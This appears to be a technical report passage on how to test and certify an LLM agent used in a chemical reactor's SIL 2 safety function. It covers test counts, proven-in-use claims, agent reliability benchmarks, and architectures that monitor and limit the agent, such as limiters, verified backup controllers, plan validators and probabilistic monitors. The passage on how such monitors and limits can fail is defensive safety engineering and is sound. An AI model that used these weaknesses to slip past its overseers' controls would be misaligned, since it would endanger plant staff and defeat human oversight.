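Annex D also describes a different kind of test that covers the range of inputs evenly, regardless of how often each input occurs. For two variables, Annex D gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 as the number of tests needed to check the trip threshold to within 1% of the measuring range. With four variables, such as three temperatures and the coolant flow, the same precision would take 100 million tests. The operator log has no measuring range, so this method cannot cover the agent's text inputs.

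### What the count assumes

The 767 tests are convincing only if the test situations occur in the same proportions as in real operation, the runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and the team detects every failure. The agent in service must also be the version that passed.

The first condition is the hardest to meet for the reactor. Suppose one loss of cooling in 200 happens while the plant restarts after a site-wide power cut, when the log is full of routine restart messages. If the test team never thought of this situation and the agent always fails in it, the agent can pass all 767 tests and still fail on 0.5% of demands, more than the 0.39% allowed. The test situations therefore have to cover more than 99.6% of real demands, or the team needs other grounds for confidence in the rest.

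One reactor cannot supply enough data to check this, because at one loss of cooling every ten years it has only about three demands in 30 years. A hundred similar reactors would have about 300, which is still too few to estimate reliably the frequency of a situation that occurs once in 200 demands. Engineers can add records of near misses, such as pump failures that operators corrected in time, but much of the profile will still depend on expert judgement. The calculated confidence of 95% does not account for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

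Hidden dependencies can also make test conditions differ from those in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical application whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. The reactor agent might depend on a remote licence check that always succeeds in the test laboratory. A network fault at the plant could then stop the agent during a demand.

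The count is also sensitive to missed failures. Suppose the test oracle detects only 80% of the agent's dangerous failures, perhaps because it checks that the quench valve started to move but not that it opened fully. If 767 tests reveal no failures, they show only that the probability of a detectable dangerous failure is below 0.0039. The total for the agent could be as high as 0.0049. Adding the 0.0061 for the rest of the function gives 0.0110, which misses the SIL 2 target.

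The version includes everything that influences a decision, namely the weights, prompt, tools, settings and memory contents. Software can carry data from one run to the next unnoticed. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up and uses the leftover contents to generate random numbers. Successive runs therefore do not begin from the same defined state. An agent that saves notes has the same problem unless the team clears its memory before each test and the plant clears it before each demand.

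### Why repeated runs add little

A team that has built 50 simulated scenarios can easily run each one 20 times and report 1,000 clean tests. But 20 runs of the same scenario share the same temperatures, the same log entries and therefore the same possible causes of failure. Statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective number of trials:

effective trials = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of scenarios, k is the number of runs of each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With m = 50, k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent trials, far fewer than the 767 needed. More runs of the same 50 scenarios could not raise this number above 100.

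The correlation would be about 0.5 if the agent failed half the time in a few bad scenarios and never in any others. Twenty runs of a bad scenario would almost certainly reveal the problem, but a single run would have an even chance of doing so. The 20 runs therefore provide about as much evidence as single runs of two different scenarios. If the agent always responds identically to identical inputs, the correlation is 1 and repeats add nothing. The formula strictly describes the precision of an estimated average, so it is only a guide to how much evidence a series without failures provides. The team also can't know the real correlation until it has seen some failures.

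Of the 6,300 runs in the SIL 2 plan, 2,700 inject faults. The other 3,600 cover 18 scenarios in 20 versions each, with ten runs of every version. If the correlation between those ten runs is 0.5, the 3,600 runs give about as much information as 655 independent trials. Even that figure is too high, because it treats the 20 versions of a scenario as independent although they share a cause of cooling failure. The plan also gives rare combinations extra weight, and the team could correct for this only if it knew how often each situation occurs in practice.

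To support a numerical claim, the team needs fewer runs if it draws 767 different situations from the operational profile and runs each once. With 20 runs per situation and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same situation, it would need 403 situations and 8,060 runs. Repeated runs can also show how often a sampling agent fails in a particular situation that already worries the engineers.

### Proven in use

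An owner who cannot test enough might instead argue that a component is dependable because it has already worked long enough without dangerous failures. Functional safety engineers call this claim "proven in use", and Annex D is mainly about the evidence for it. The annex suggests using such evidence for operating systems, compilers and library components, and says that software developed for SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after a suitable period of success in many applications. Users can combine experience from several sites if every site ran the identical version under a similar operational profile and had an effective system for reporting failures.

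At one demand every ten years, the reactor agent would need 7,670 years of operation to accumulate 767 demands. A hundred identical reactors, all with the same model and prompt, would take 77 years. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes "proven in use" as the easiest and cheapest of five ways to bring learned software closer to the standards. But it notes that the program has to stay completely the same, which rules out retraining, and that IEC 61508 requires a record of a year or more.

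The supplier of a language model might offer a much larger record, since some models handle millions of conversations a day. But hardly any of those conversations resemble a loss of cooling, and nobody checked each answer for a dangerous error. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a comparable offer for conventional software, in which a client wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function. The client has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, more than three times the number the formula requires. They reply that simply putting such numbers into the formula will generally not work. The input to one run is everything the system receives from start-up to shut-down, in order and with its relative timing. Such a sequence is very unlikely to recur exactly, so it is hard to show that future inputs will follow the distribution in the log.

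This objection applies to the agent too, because the input to each decision is a long text that may never recur word for word. Engineers can group inputs that they expect the agent to treat alike, such as all log entries about planned pump switches, but the argument then depends on the agent doing so, which is doubtful for a language model. The third edition of Part 7 could change what assessors accept, since IEC lists new wording, explanations and examples on "proven in use" among the edition's main changes.

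### Where testing alone runs out

Ladkin and Littlewood name two papers from 1993 as the classic works on the limits of such evidence. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or 342,000 years. They also argued that models that extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and correct faults still require too much testing, and that redundant programs help only if they fail independently. Demonstrating that independence at such low failure rates takes as much testing as the original problem.

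In the other paper, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion through probability theory. Someone who has seen a system work for a certain time without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of working for the same time again. For demands, one simple version of this rule starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean demands, the chance of m more without a failure is then:

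(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 767 tests without a failure, the chance of passing another 767 is about 50%. Those would be poor odds for a braking system that acts thousands of times a year. But the reactor is expected to produce only three demands in 30 years, and the chance of handling all three is 768/771, or 99.6%. Testing is a realistic source of evidence for a rarely used SIL 2 function because the tests far outnumber the expected demands. The result assumes that the three real demands come from the same distribution as the tests.

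Ladkin and Littlewood nevertheless see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone at SIL 2, 3 and 4. For the reactor agent, their warning is justified more by uncertainty about its operational profile than by the number of runs. The IEC's draft of the standard also doesn't allow claims below 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, for a single safety-related system. A note describes these limits as what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

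### Combining tests with other evidence

Littlewood and Strigini's observer knows nothing about the system except its record. An assessor usually knows more, and Ladkin and Littlewood refer to work from 2013 that combines test results with evidence that the software has no faults. This approach is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start with a degree of belief and update it with evidence. They normally require a complete prior distribution (a probability for every possible failure rate), which few assessors could justify. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "I am 50% sure that the agent fails on no more than one demand in 1,000", and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

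Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the limit that the owner has to meet. In the least favourable case, a good agent fails with probability exactly ε, and a bad one fails only slightly more often than b, which makes it the hardest kind to detect. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least:

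θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table shows how many clean tests bring this confidence to 95% for the reactor agent, with b = 0.0039.

| Initial confidence θ | If the belief is "it never fails dangerously" (ε = 0) | If the belief is "at most one failure in 1,000 demands" (ε = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 192 | 258 |
| 50% | 754 | 1,013 |
| 10% | 1,316 | 1,769 |

Strong prior evidence considerably reduces the work. For conventional software, this evidence might come from code reviews, formal proofs and a disciplined development process. The agent mostly lacks these sources, so an initial confidence of 90% would be hard to defend, and the belief that a language model never fails dangerously would be even harder to defend.

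The "95% confidence" in the earlier table means that an agent at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent is good enough. By the same calculation, an assessor who starts with 10% confidence in "at most one failure in 1,000" can justify only 51% confidence in it after 767 tests without a failure.

Even this sceptical assessor needs no more than 1,769 tests, which take about 59 hours of simulation. The method accounts for doubts about the agent but not for doubts about the test situations. Running 2,000 tests on the wrong profile would raise the calculated confidence just as much as running them on the right one.

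### A target borrowed from safety sensors

Morikawa and Matsubara propose a different source for the numerical target. They note that a learned component resembles a sensor, since its output varies with its surroundings and is sometimes wrong. IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people near machines, already sets limits for dangerous errors of this kind. They adapt its condition for the probability P that an output is acceptable:

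P > 1 − L / D

L is the highest permitted frequency of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of outputs the system requests per hour. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara arrive at an error probability below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per output. This matches an L of 10⁻⁷, the SIL 3 limit, and a D of 4.

Testing such a figure directly would take about 120 million outputs without a failure. Their example avoids this by measuring how far the outputs scatter. A learned component estimates the distance to an object, and its errors follow a normal distribution. If the largest safe error is about 5.6 times the standard deviation, larger errors have a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Engineers can estimate the standard deviation from a few thousand measurements and use it to calculate this probability.

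The shortcut assumes that the bell curve still holds for errors far larger than anyone has measured. That is a bold assumption even for a distance sensor, and the reactor agent has no comparable error to measure. It either trips in time or it does not, so 1,000 correct trips show no variation from which to estimate the chance of a missed one. Its response time varies and could be analysed this way, but repeated status requests would probably make very late responses more common than a bell curve predicts.

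The formula also gives a misleading result for rare demands. With one demand in ten years and the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, L/D is about 0.088, which would allow the agent to fail on almost 9% of demands, whereas the low-demand limit for SIL 2 is 1%. The proposal is more useful for components that produce outputs many times a day. Morikawa and Matsubara say that each industry still needs to discuss whether the sensor specification suits learned systems.

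### How reliable are current agents?

Published measurements show how far general-purpose agents are from such targets, though they cannot supply a figure for the reactor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

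Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it. Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency by averaging (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that missed every trip would score 1, so a high score shows only that the agent is repeatable.

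Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times, which matters when each attempt counts. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Replacing the reactor's model with a more capable one would therefore not necessarily make its decisions more repeatable.

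The researchers also ran disturbance tests similar to those proposed for the reactor. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording. That sensitivity is the more worrying weakness for an agent that reads an operator log, because technicians describe the same pump in many different ways.

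The newer models' average confidence matched their average success rate more closely than that of earlier models. Their ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. If an owner planned to have the reactor agent call an operator whenever it was unsure, the agent would need to recognise the particular cases in which it was about to fail.

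These benchmarks are too small to test a SIL 2 claim, even if their tasks were relevant. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous specifications, in the other 24. Passing 26 independent tasks without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below about 11% at 95% confidence, which is not enough even for SIL 1. Passing all 165 GAIA tasks would show that it is below about 1.8%. The five attempts at each task add little, for the reason given above. The errors in almost half of the airline tasks also show that a test oracle can easily be wrong, even in a widely used benchmark.

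The measured rates could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for the reactor. The reactor's agent has a few tools and essentially one decision to make, which is a narrower job than searching the web, so it might do much better. But it has only two minutes and will meet its real task about three times in 30 years, possibly in circumstances that nobody simulated. A failed benchmark task is also not the same as a dangerous failure. Tripping a healthy reactor is an error, but in the original example the owner only loses a batch.

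Other features of the study limit its use for a plant. The researchers tried only one surrounding program per benchmark, and another program could have produced a different pattern of failures. They used a language model to judge safety violations, and they acknowledge that this method has reliability problems of its own. They also keep safety out of their overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For the reactor agent, a dangerous failure on 1% of demands would be more than twice what the fault tree allows.

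## Which designs reduce what must be claimed for the agent?

The owner can avoid most of the difficulty of proving the agent's decisions by leaving the trip to equipment that engineers can verify. If a conventional safety function can always trip the reactor, the owner doesn't have to claim a failure probability for the agent's trip decision, but still has to show how often the agent causes demands on that function. Agents supervised this way have recovered from many faults in laboratories and simulations, but the evidence is far from what a SIL 2 function needs.

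The text of ISO/IEC TR 5469 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to one that relies only on better AI. The table compares five such designs for the reactor.

| Design | What must reach SIL 2 | What the owner must still show about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conventional safety function | The complete chain of sensors, logic and valves | How often it causes demands |
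| Supervision function that limits commands | The limiter, its sensors and its means of overriding the agent | That every command within the limits is safe, unless another function can trip the reactor |
| Verified backup controller | The backup, the monitor that triggers it, the switch, and the sensors and valves they use | How often it forces a switch |
| Barrier function | The calculation, its model of the process, the sensors and the valves | How often it drives the process to the boundary |
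| Check of each plan before execution | The checker, its model of the plant and the fallback, unless another function can trip the reactor | How often it fails to find an acceptable plan in time |

### A separate conventional safety function

The simplest design keeps the fixed trip rule and moves the agent into the ordinary control system, which is usage level C. The rule has its own transmitters, controller and valves, and the agent has no connection that could block, delay or end a trip. In the fault tree calculation, the safety function fails on 0.0061 of demands, even if every decision the agent makes is wrong.

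This figure holds only if the agent cannot change the conditions for which engineers designed the function. In this example, the reactor normally runs at 80 °C, and the quench works only if it is fully open before the contents reach 140 °C. After a loss of cooling, the contents heat up by 0.5 °C a second, which gives the two minutes used so far. The rule trips at 110 °C, which leaves 60 seconds for valves that need 20. If the agent chooses a richer mixture that heats up by 2 °C a second, the contents pass 140 °C only 15 seconds after the rule trips, before the valves are fully open, and the vessel may burst although the safety function worked as designed.

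Shared equipment is another weakness. If the agent controls production through the same feed valve that the trip has to close, its constant small adjustments may wear the valve faster and raise the valve's failure rate.

### Limits on the agent's commands

A supervision function can prevent the agent from setting a dangerous mixture by checking every command and replacing any that falls outside a permitted range. TR 5469 mentions the name "safety cage" for this design. In the example, the trip function works only if the mixture stays within its limits, so the supervision function needs the same integrity as the trip function, which a few lines of code in the agent's own loop program would not provide.

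A limiter, like the formal checks described earlier, cannot supply a missing trip command, so the reactor would still need something like the 60-second timer.

Fixed limits also work poorly for processes that respond slowly. TR 5469 explains that what is unsafe depends on the state of the process, which lags behind the controller's output. A feed valve at 50% may be safe while the cooling jacket is clean and the contents are at 80 °C, but dangerous if the jacket is fouled or the contents have reached 120 °C.

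### A verified controller that takes over

In a Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor watches the process, and a simple, verified controller takes over when necessary. For the reactor, the backup could be a conventional temperature controller or, more simply, the trip. TR 5469 allows the monitor to use AI, but engineers then have to consider how independent the monitor is of the system it watches.

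The monitor could examine the agent's inputs, its outputs or the process. According to TR 5469, simple boundaries on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when there are many variables, and a free-text log makes those gaps even harder to detect. The model's confidence is also a poor signal, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Temperature and coolant flow are better signals for the reactor, because they show approaching danger whatever error the agent has made.

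The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state. Suppose the monitor checks the temperature every 5 seconds, the switch takes up to 5 seconds and the valves take 20 seconds. In those 30 seconds the contents can warm up by 15 °C, so the monitor must react at 125 °C or below. With the richer mixture they would warm up by 60 °C, and the monitor would have to react at 80 °C or below. The reactor normally operates at 80 °C, so no threshold would both protect it and let it run.

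The backup can also be unavailable when the monitor triggers it, for example because the quench tank is empty. The monitor should therefore check the tank continuously and, if it is empty, stop production before a quench is needed.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function replaces the fixed threshold with a safety margin that depends on the state of the process. For the reactor, the margin h could be:

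h = 140 − T − 30 × r

T is the temperature in °C, and r is the fastest rate, in °C per second, at which it could rise over the next 30 seconds if the cooling failed. As long as h is above zero, the backup can still stop a runaway. In normal operation h is 45 °C. With the richer mixture h would be zero, so a controller that kept h above zero would reject that mixture before any cooling failure.

To keep h from falling below zero, the controller limits how fast it may shrink:

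dh/dt ≥ −α × h

With α at 0.02 per second, a margin of 30 °C may shrink by up to 0.6 °C a second, and a margin of 5 °C by up to 0.1 °C a second. At each step, a program finds the feed and cooling settings that meet this condition and are closest to the agent's request. If the request already meets the condition, the program leaves it unchanged.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate. If the model assumes a clean cooling jacket and the real one is fouled, the calculated margin is too large. A transmitter that reads 10 °C too low has the same effect. There may also be no setting that meets the condition. After a complete loss of cooling, for example, the contents continue to heat up even with the feed closed, so the reactor would still need its quench. TR 5469 notes that these methods do not actively steer a process back towards safer conditions, and suggests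 using them to detect when a conventional controller should take over.

### Checking a plan before execution

The designs above judge single commands or the current state of the process. An agent can also propose a complete recovery plan, which other software checks before any part of it reaches the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe the following procedure:

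1. A separate diagnosis system detects and identifies a fault.
2. The program retrieves relevant facts about the plant, such as which valve feeds which vessel, and adds them to the prompt.
3. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format.
4. A validator outside the model accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. After a rejection, the program adds the reason to the prompt and the model tries again. When the permitted attempts run out, a conventional fallback takes over.

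A symbolic validator compares the proposal with a list of equipment and permitted transitions. It is fast and would reject a command to the neighbouring reactor's quench valve, but it cannot check whether the plant can physically reach a permitted temperature target. A validator can check this by running the proposed action in a digital twin, a simulation of the plant, starting from the plant's current state. Even a short simulation takes much longer than a symbolic check, so the model has time for fewer attempts.

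If the plant has no separate trip function, this simulation becomes part of the safety function and must reach SIL 2, a much stricter requirement than for a simulator used only in testing. With an independent trip, a mistake by the validator causes at worst an additional demand on that trip.

The tutorial contains no performance figures, but it states when a language model is the wrong choice, for example when existing rules cover the problem, when the process needs a response within milliseconds, or when the plant has few enough faults for conventional logic. The reactor's trip is a poor use of an agent by these criteria, because a rule with three transmitters already covers it. Deciding how to continue production with a partly blocked cooling jacket would be a better use.

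### A two-heater rig and random state machines

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested a similar procedure on two tasks. In one, the agent had to find a path from a fault state to normal operation through a state machine, which maps operating states and the permitted transitions between them. The task used 20 randomly generated state machines in each of ten sizes, from 4 states with 4 transitions to 25 states with 300.

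GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid path in every case within five corrections, taking less than 5 seconds on average for every size of state machine. On the largest state machines, GPT-4o succeeded at the first attempt in 80% of cases. On the same machines, a small Llama model succeeded in only 30% of cases, even after corrections, and took 37 seconds on average. It often repeated a path that had already been rejected. The state machines did not represent real plant faults, and a standard search algorithm would find the shortest path every time.

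The other task was to keep the average temperature of two small electric heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical rig, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 °C, compared with 0.76 °C for a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. On a digital twin, the errors were 0.62 °C for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 °C for the PID controller. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin, at 0.82 °C, and the two Llama models had errors of about 2 °C. The abstract describes the performance as similar to that of PID control, which is too favorable given that GPT-3.5's error on the twin was about three times the PID controller's.

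On the rig, a decision took 34 seconds on average and 73 seconds at worst. Like the chemical reactor, the rig could not be paused, so the heaters kept changing while the model worked. Its readings went out of date, and it needed more corrections as a result. On the twin, which the researchers paused during each decision, a decision took 12 seconds on average and 93 seconds at worst.

The model also made physics mistakes. In one example, it ignored heat losses. In another comparison, its prediction for 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 °C too high.

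Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that agents could begin as advisers without control over the plant. They do not present the system as ready for industry, acknowledge that the equipment was small and slow, and consider PID control the best choice where response time is critical.

### Fault recovery in two simulated plants

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to simulations of a four-tank mixing plant and a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. It used two small OpenAI models, with ten runs of each fault per model. A run counted as successful only if the validator accepted one of the model's proposals within the permitted number of corrections, which was five for the reactor.

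| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing plant: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: blockage | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing plant: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
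| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Runs with GPT-4.1-mini lasted 33 seconds on average in the mixing plant and 52 seconds in the reactor. A single call to the model took 2 to 3 seconds. Most of the remaining time went on simulation, data retrieval and repeated attempts.

The stuck cooling valve is the case closest to this report's example. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two corrections per run, and the runs lasted 54 seconds on average. The 60-second timer proposed for the reactor could have cut off many of those runs. The agent in the study also had an easier task, because it only chose new targets for temperature, level and feed while conventional controllers ran the plant.

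In the mixing plant, neither model left out a required pump or valve. GPT-4o-mini's errors with the degraded pump were unnecessary activations, 71 out of 184. This is encouraging for a trip, where a missing command is the dangerous error. But ten successes out of ten only rule out a failure probability above 26% at 95% confidence, and the hundreds of correct commands came from a few repeated scenarios, so they can't be counted as independent tests.

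The fallback could still protect the plant after a failed run in the study, so a failed run is not necessarily dangerous. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about the probability of dangerous failure. They acknowledge that the twin can test a plan only against faults that engineers have already modelled, that the agent received the fault's identity from another system, and that nobody has tested the approach on larger plants. They also rule out the approach for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

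### From a written rule to an executable check

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model only during design. It reads ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems in machinery, and helps engineers derive a rule for the distance between a person and a robot:

d ≥ v × t + 1.5 × b

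Here d is the current distance, v the highest speed at which the two can approach each other, t the time from camera image to stop signal, and b the robot's longest braking distance. Engineers have to verify the rule before use.

While the robot works, a smaller neural network finds people in the camera images. A conventional program then calculates the distance and applies the rule, which determines whether the robot stops, slows down or continues at full speed. Two computer boards do this in parallel and monitor each other.

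In a test of 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the signal took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and 58 at worst. A person approaching at 2 metres per second would cover 12 centimetres in 58 milliseconds. When the researchers injected faults, the system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a lost signal between the boards in 52. It took 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the researchers had chosen a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person could cover 4 metres in that time, so the other board would need its own working camera. A board took about 40 seconds to restart after the voltage drop.

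Huang and colleagues describe a practical path towards Category 3 and Performance Level d, but do not claim certification. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function, and Performance Level d is roughly comparable to SIL 2. They do not report how often the network misses a person, which is the most important number for a safety claim. If both boards run the same network, they could miss the same person. More ambitious functions for recognising unusual objects and behaviour ran only on a separate workstation. They scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

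Using a language model to draft the program, as in the earlier trip example, suits the reactor better than the robot. The reactor's safety function measures temperature directly and does not have to recognise people in images, so no learned component would take part in the trip.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour

A monitor can also try to predict a dangerous failure from the agent's past behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one. During operation, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will remain safe and intervenes if that probability falls below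 a threshold.

For the reactor, one situation might be "coolant flow low, no trip yet, pump status requested twice". If the agent tripped the reactor in time in 24 of 30 recorded cases of this situation, the estimated probability of a timely trip is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would trip the reactor immediately because 0.8 is below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without the monitor, 41% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59% of its tasks. When the monitor added a warning to the prompt, 14% were unsafe and the agent completed 48%. When it stopped the agent instead, 2.6% were unsafe, but the agent completed only 10%.

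The monitor was also tested on a driving simulator, which used conventional logic and neural networks but no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before a violation, depending on the scenario. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. A warning of 0.01 seconds would be useless for a reactor whose valves take 20 seconds to operate.

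The method can guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The guarantee requires at least 185 recorded runs in the driving scenarios and from 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks, but the experiments used only 30. Wang and colleagues say they were testing practical usefulness, not certifying the model.

Even with enough runs, a margin of 0.1 is too wide for the reactor, because the true failure probability could be as high as 0.105 when the calculated one is 0.005. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 could take up to about 10,000 times as many runs. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant to the agent's next step. This assumption would fail if the agent had saved a note about the standby pump and the monitor left it out. A ProbGuard monitor could give operators an early warning, but the owner should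 not count on it in the SIL calculation.

### Three layers of probabilistic guarantees

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can establish an agent's safety, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers, which could work like this in the reactor:

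- The user layer checks a plan against permissions and rules before looking at the plant. It would reject a recovery plan that opens the quench valve without closing the feed.
- The operational layer compares the plant's current state with the conditions for which engineers approved the system. It would restrict the agent if the quench tank were empty or a transmitter offline.
- The functional layer enforces physical limits while the plan runs, for example with a barrier function.

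Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees with a certain probability. The guarantee of the user layer supplies the assumption of the operational layer, whose guarantee in turn supplies that of the functional layer. If U, O and F mean that the respective guarantees hold, the probability that the whole system is safe is:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

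If engineers know only the separate probabilities, they can still calculate a lower limit:

P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a care home. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the lower limit is 0.77. The first formula gives 0.86 if each layer is assumed to perform better on plans that have passed the earlier checks. These numbers are illustrative and loosely based on published results. To stay within the 0.0039 available for the reactor agent, three equally reliable layers could each fail on at most 0.0013 of demands.

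Neither formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but both need probabilities that nobody yet knows how to estimate well for an agent. Each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so standard statistics for independent samples do not apply. The estimates also become invalid if the model or the operating conditions change. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can affect them all, and the calculated limit may be too low to be useful. Bensalem and colleagues call the formulas a target for certification, not certificates an owner could use today. They also restrict the proposal to agents that have time for all the checks.

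The point about timing is convincing, since a check made before a plan starts cannot predict that the pump will fail a minute later. But the calculation treats a failure in any layer as unsafe, so a very reliable functional layer cannot make up for a weak user layer. In the reactor, a conventional trip can make up for a weak user layer, because it stops a runaway whether or not the agent's plan was sensible. The separate safety function is therefore easier to justify wherever a simple safe state exists.

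### Does a tight limiter make the agent useless?

TR 5469 raises this objection itself. If the limits are too narrow, the AI system behaves much like the limiter, and there is little reason to have the AI. Bensalem and colleagues similarly note that a sufficiently cautious layer could block every action and still count as safe. The loss of usefulness can be large, as in the ProbGuard experiment where stopping the agent cut the share of tasks completed from 59% to 10%.

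The objection is partly right for the reactor. The owner wanted the agent to avoid unnecessary trips, including those caused by two transmitters that have drifted together. If the fixed rule always trips at 110 °C, the agent can't prevent such a trip once the readings reach that temperature.

The agent can still act before a trip. It could notice that two transmitters are drifting and ask for calibration, or respond to the note about a noisy pump by reducing the feed an hour before the pump fails. Either action could save a batch without giving the agent authority over the trip. A limit that moves with the process, like the margin h, also leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed limit set for the worst case. The agent does lose the ability to overrule a trip, which is the ability that requires the most demanding safety claim.

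### Demands that the agent causes

An agent outside the safety function can still make the plant more dangerous by causing more demands. Suppose the owner improves the valves slightly, so that the trip function has a PFDavg of 0.005. The frequency of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by this figure:

| Demands on the safety function | Hazardous events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
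| One in ten years | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| One a year | 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 | 200 years |

The safety function still meets SIL 2, but runaways have become ten times as frequent. To restore the original frequency, the owner would need a PFDavg of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 range.

The owner could try to prove that the agent rarely causes demands. Showing with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one demand every ten years would take about 30 years of operation without such a demand, or one year on each of 30 identical reactors. The owner could instead assume a pessimistic rate, such as one demand a year, and build a SIL 3 trip function. This costs more but requires less evidence about the agent. The owner still has to check in service that the agent doesn't cause demands more often than assumed.

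A third option is a limiter that keeps the cooling above a minimum. If the agent sends one dangerous cooling command a year and the limiter misses one in ten, the agent adds 0.1 demands a year. Together with the original 0.1, that makes 0.2 demands a year, or 0.001 hazardous events a year. The limiter has to be separate from the ordinary control system, because analysts give that system no credit for stopping events that it causes.

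All these calculations assume that demands caused by the agent are no harder to handle than others. That may be wrong, because an agent can reduce the cooling and increase the feed at the same time. Suppose it causes 0.9 demands a year, and in one in 50 of them the reaction heats up too quickly for the quench. The total then rises to about 0.023 hazardous events a year, or one in 44 years. Making the trip logic or the valves more reliable would barely change this figure, so the owner would have to limit the combinations of feed and cooling that the agent can choose.

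## Who must verify and assess the agent, and how independent must they be?

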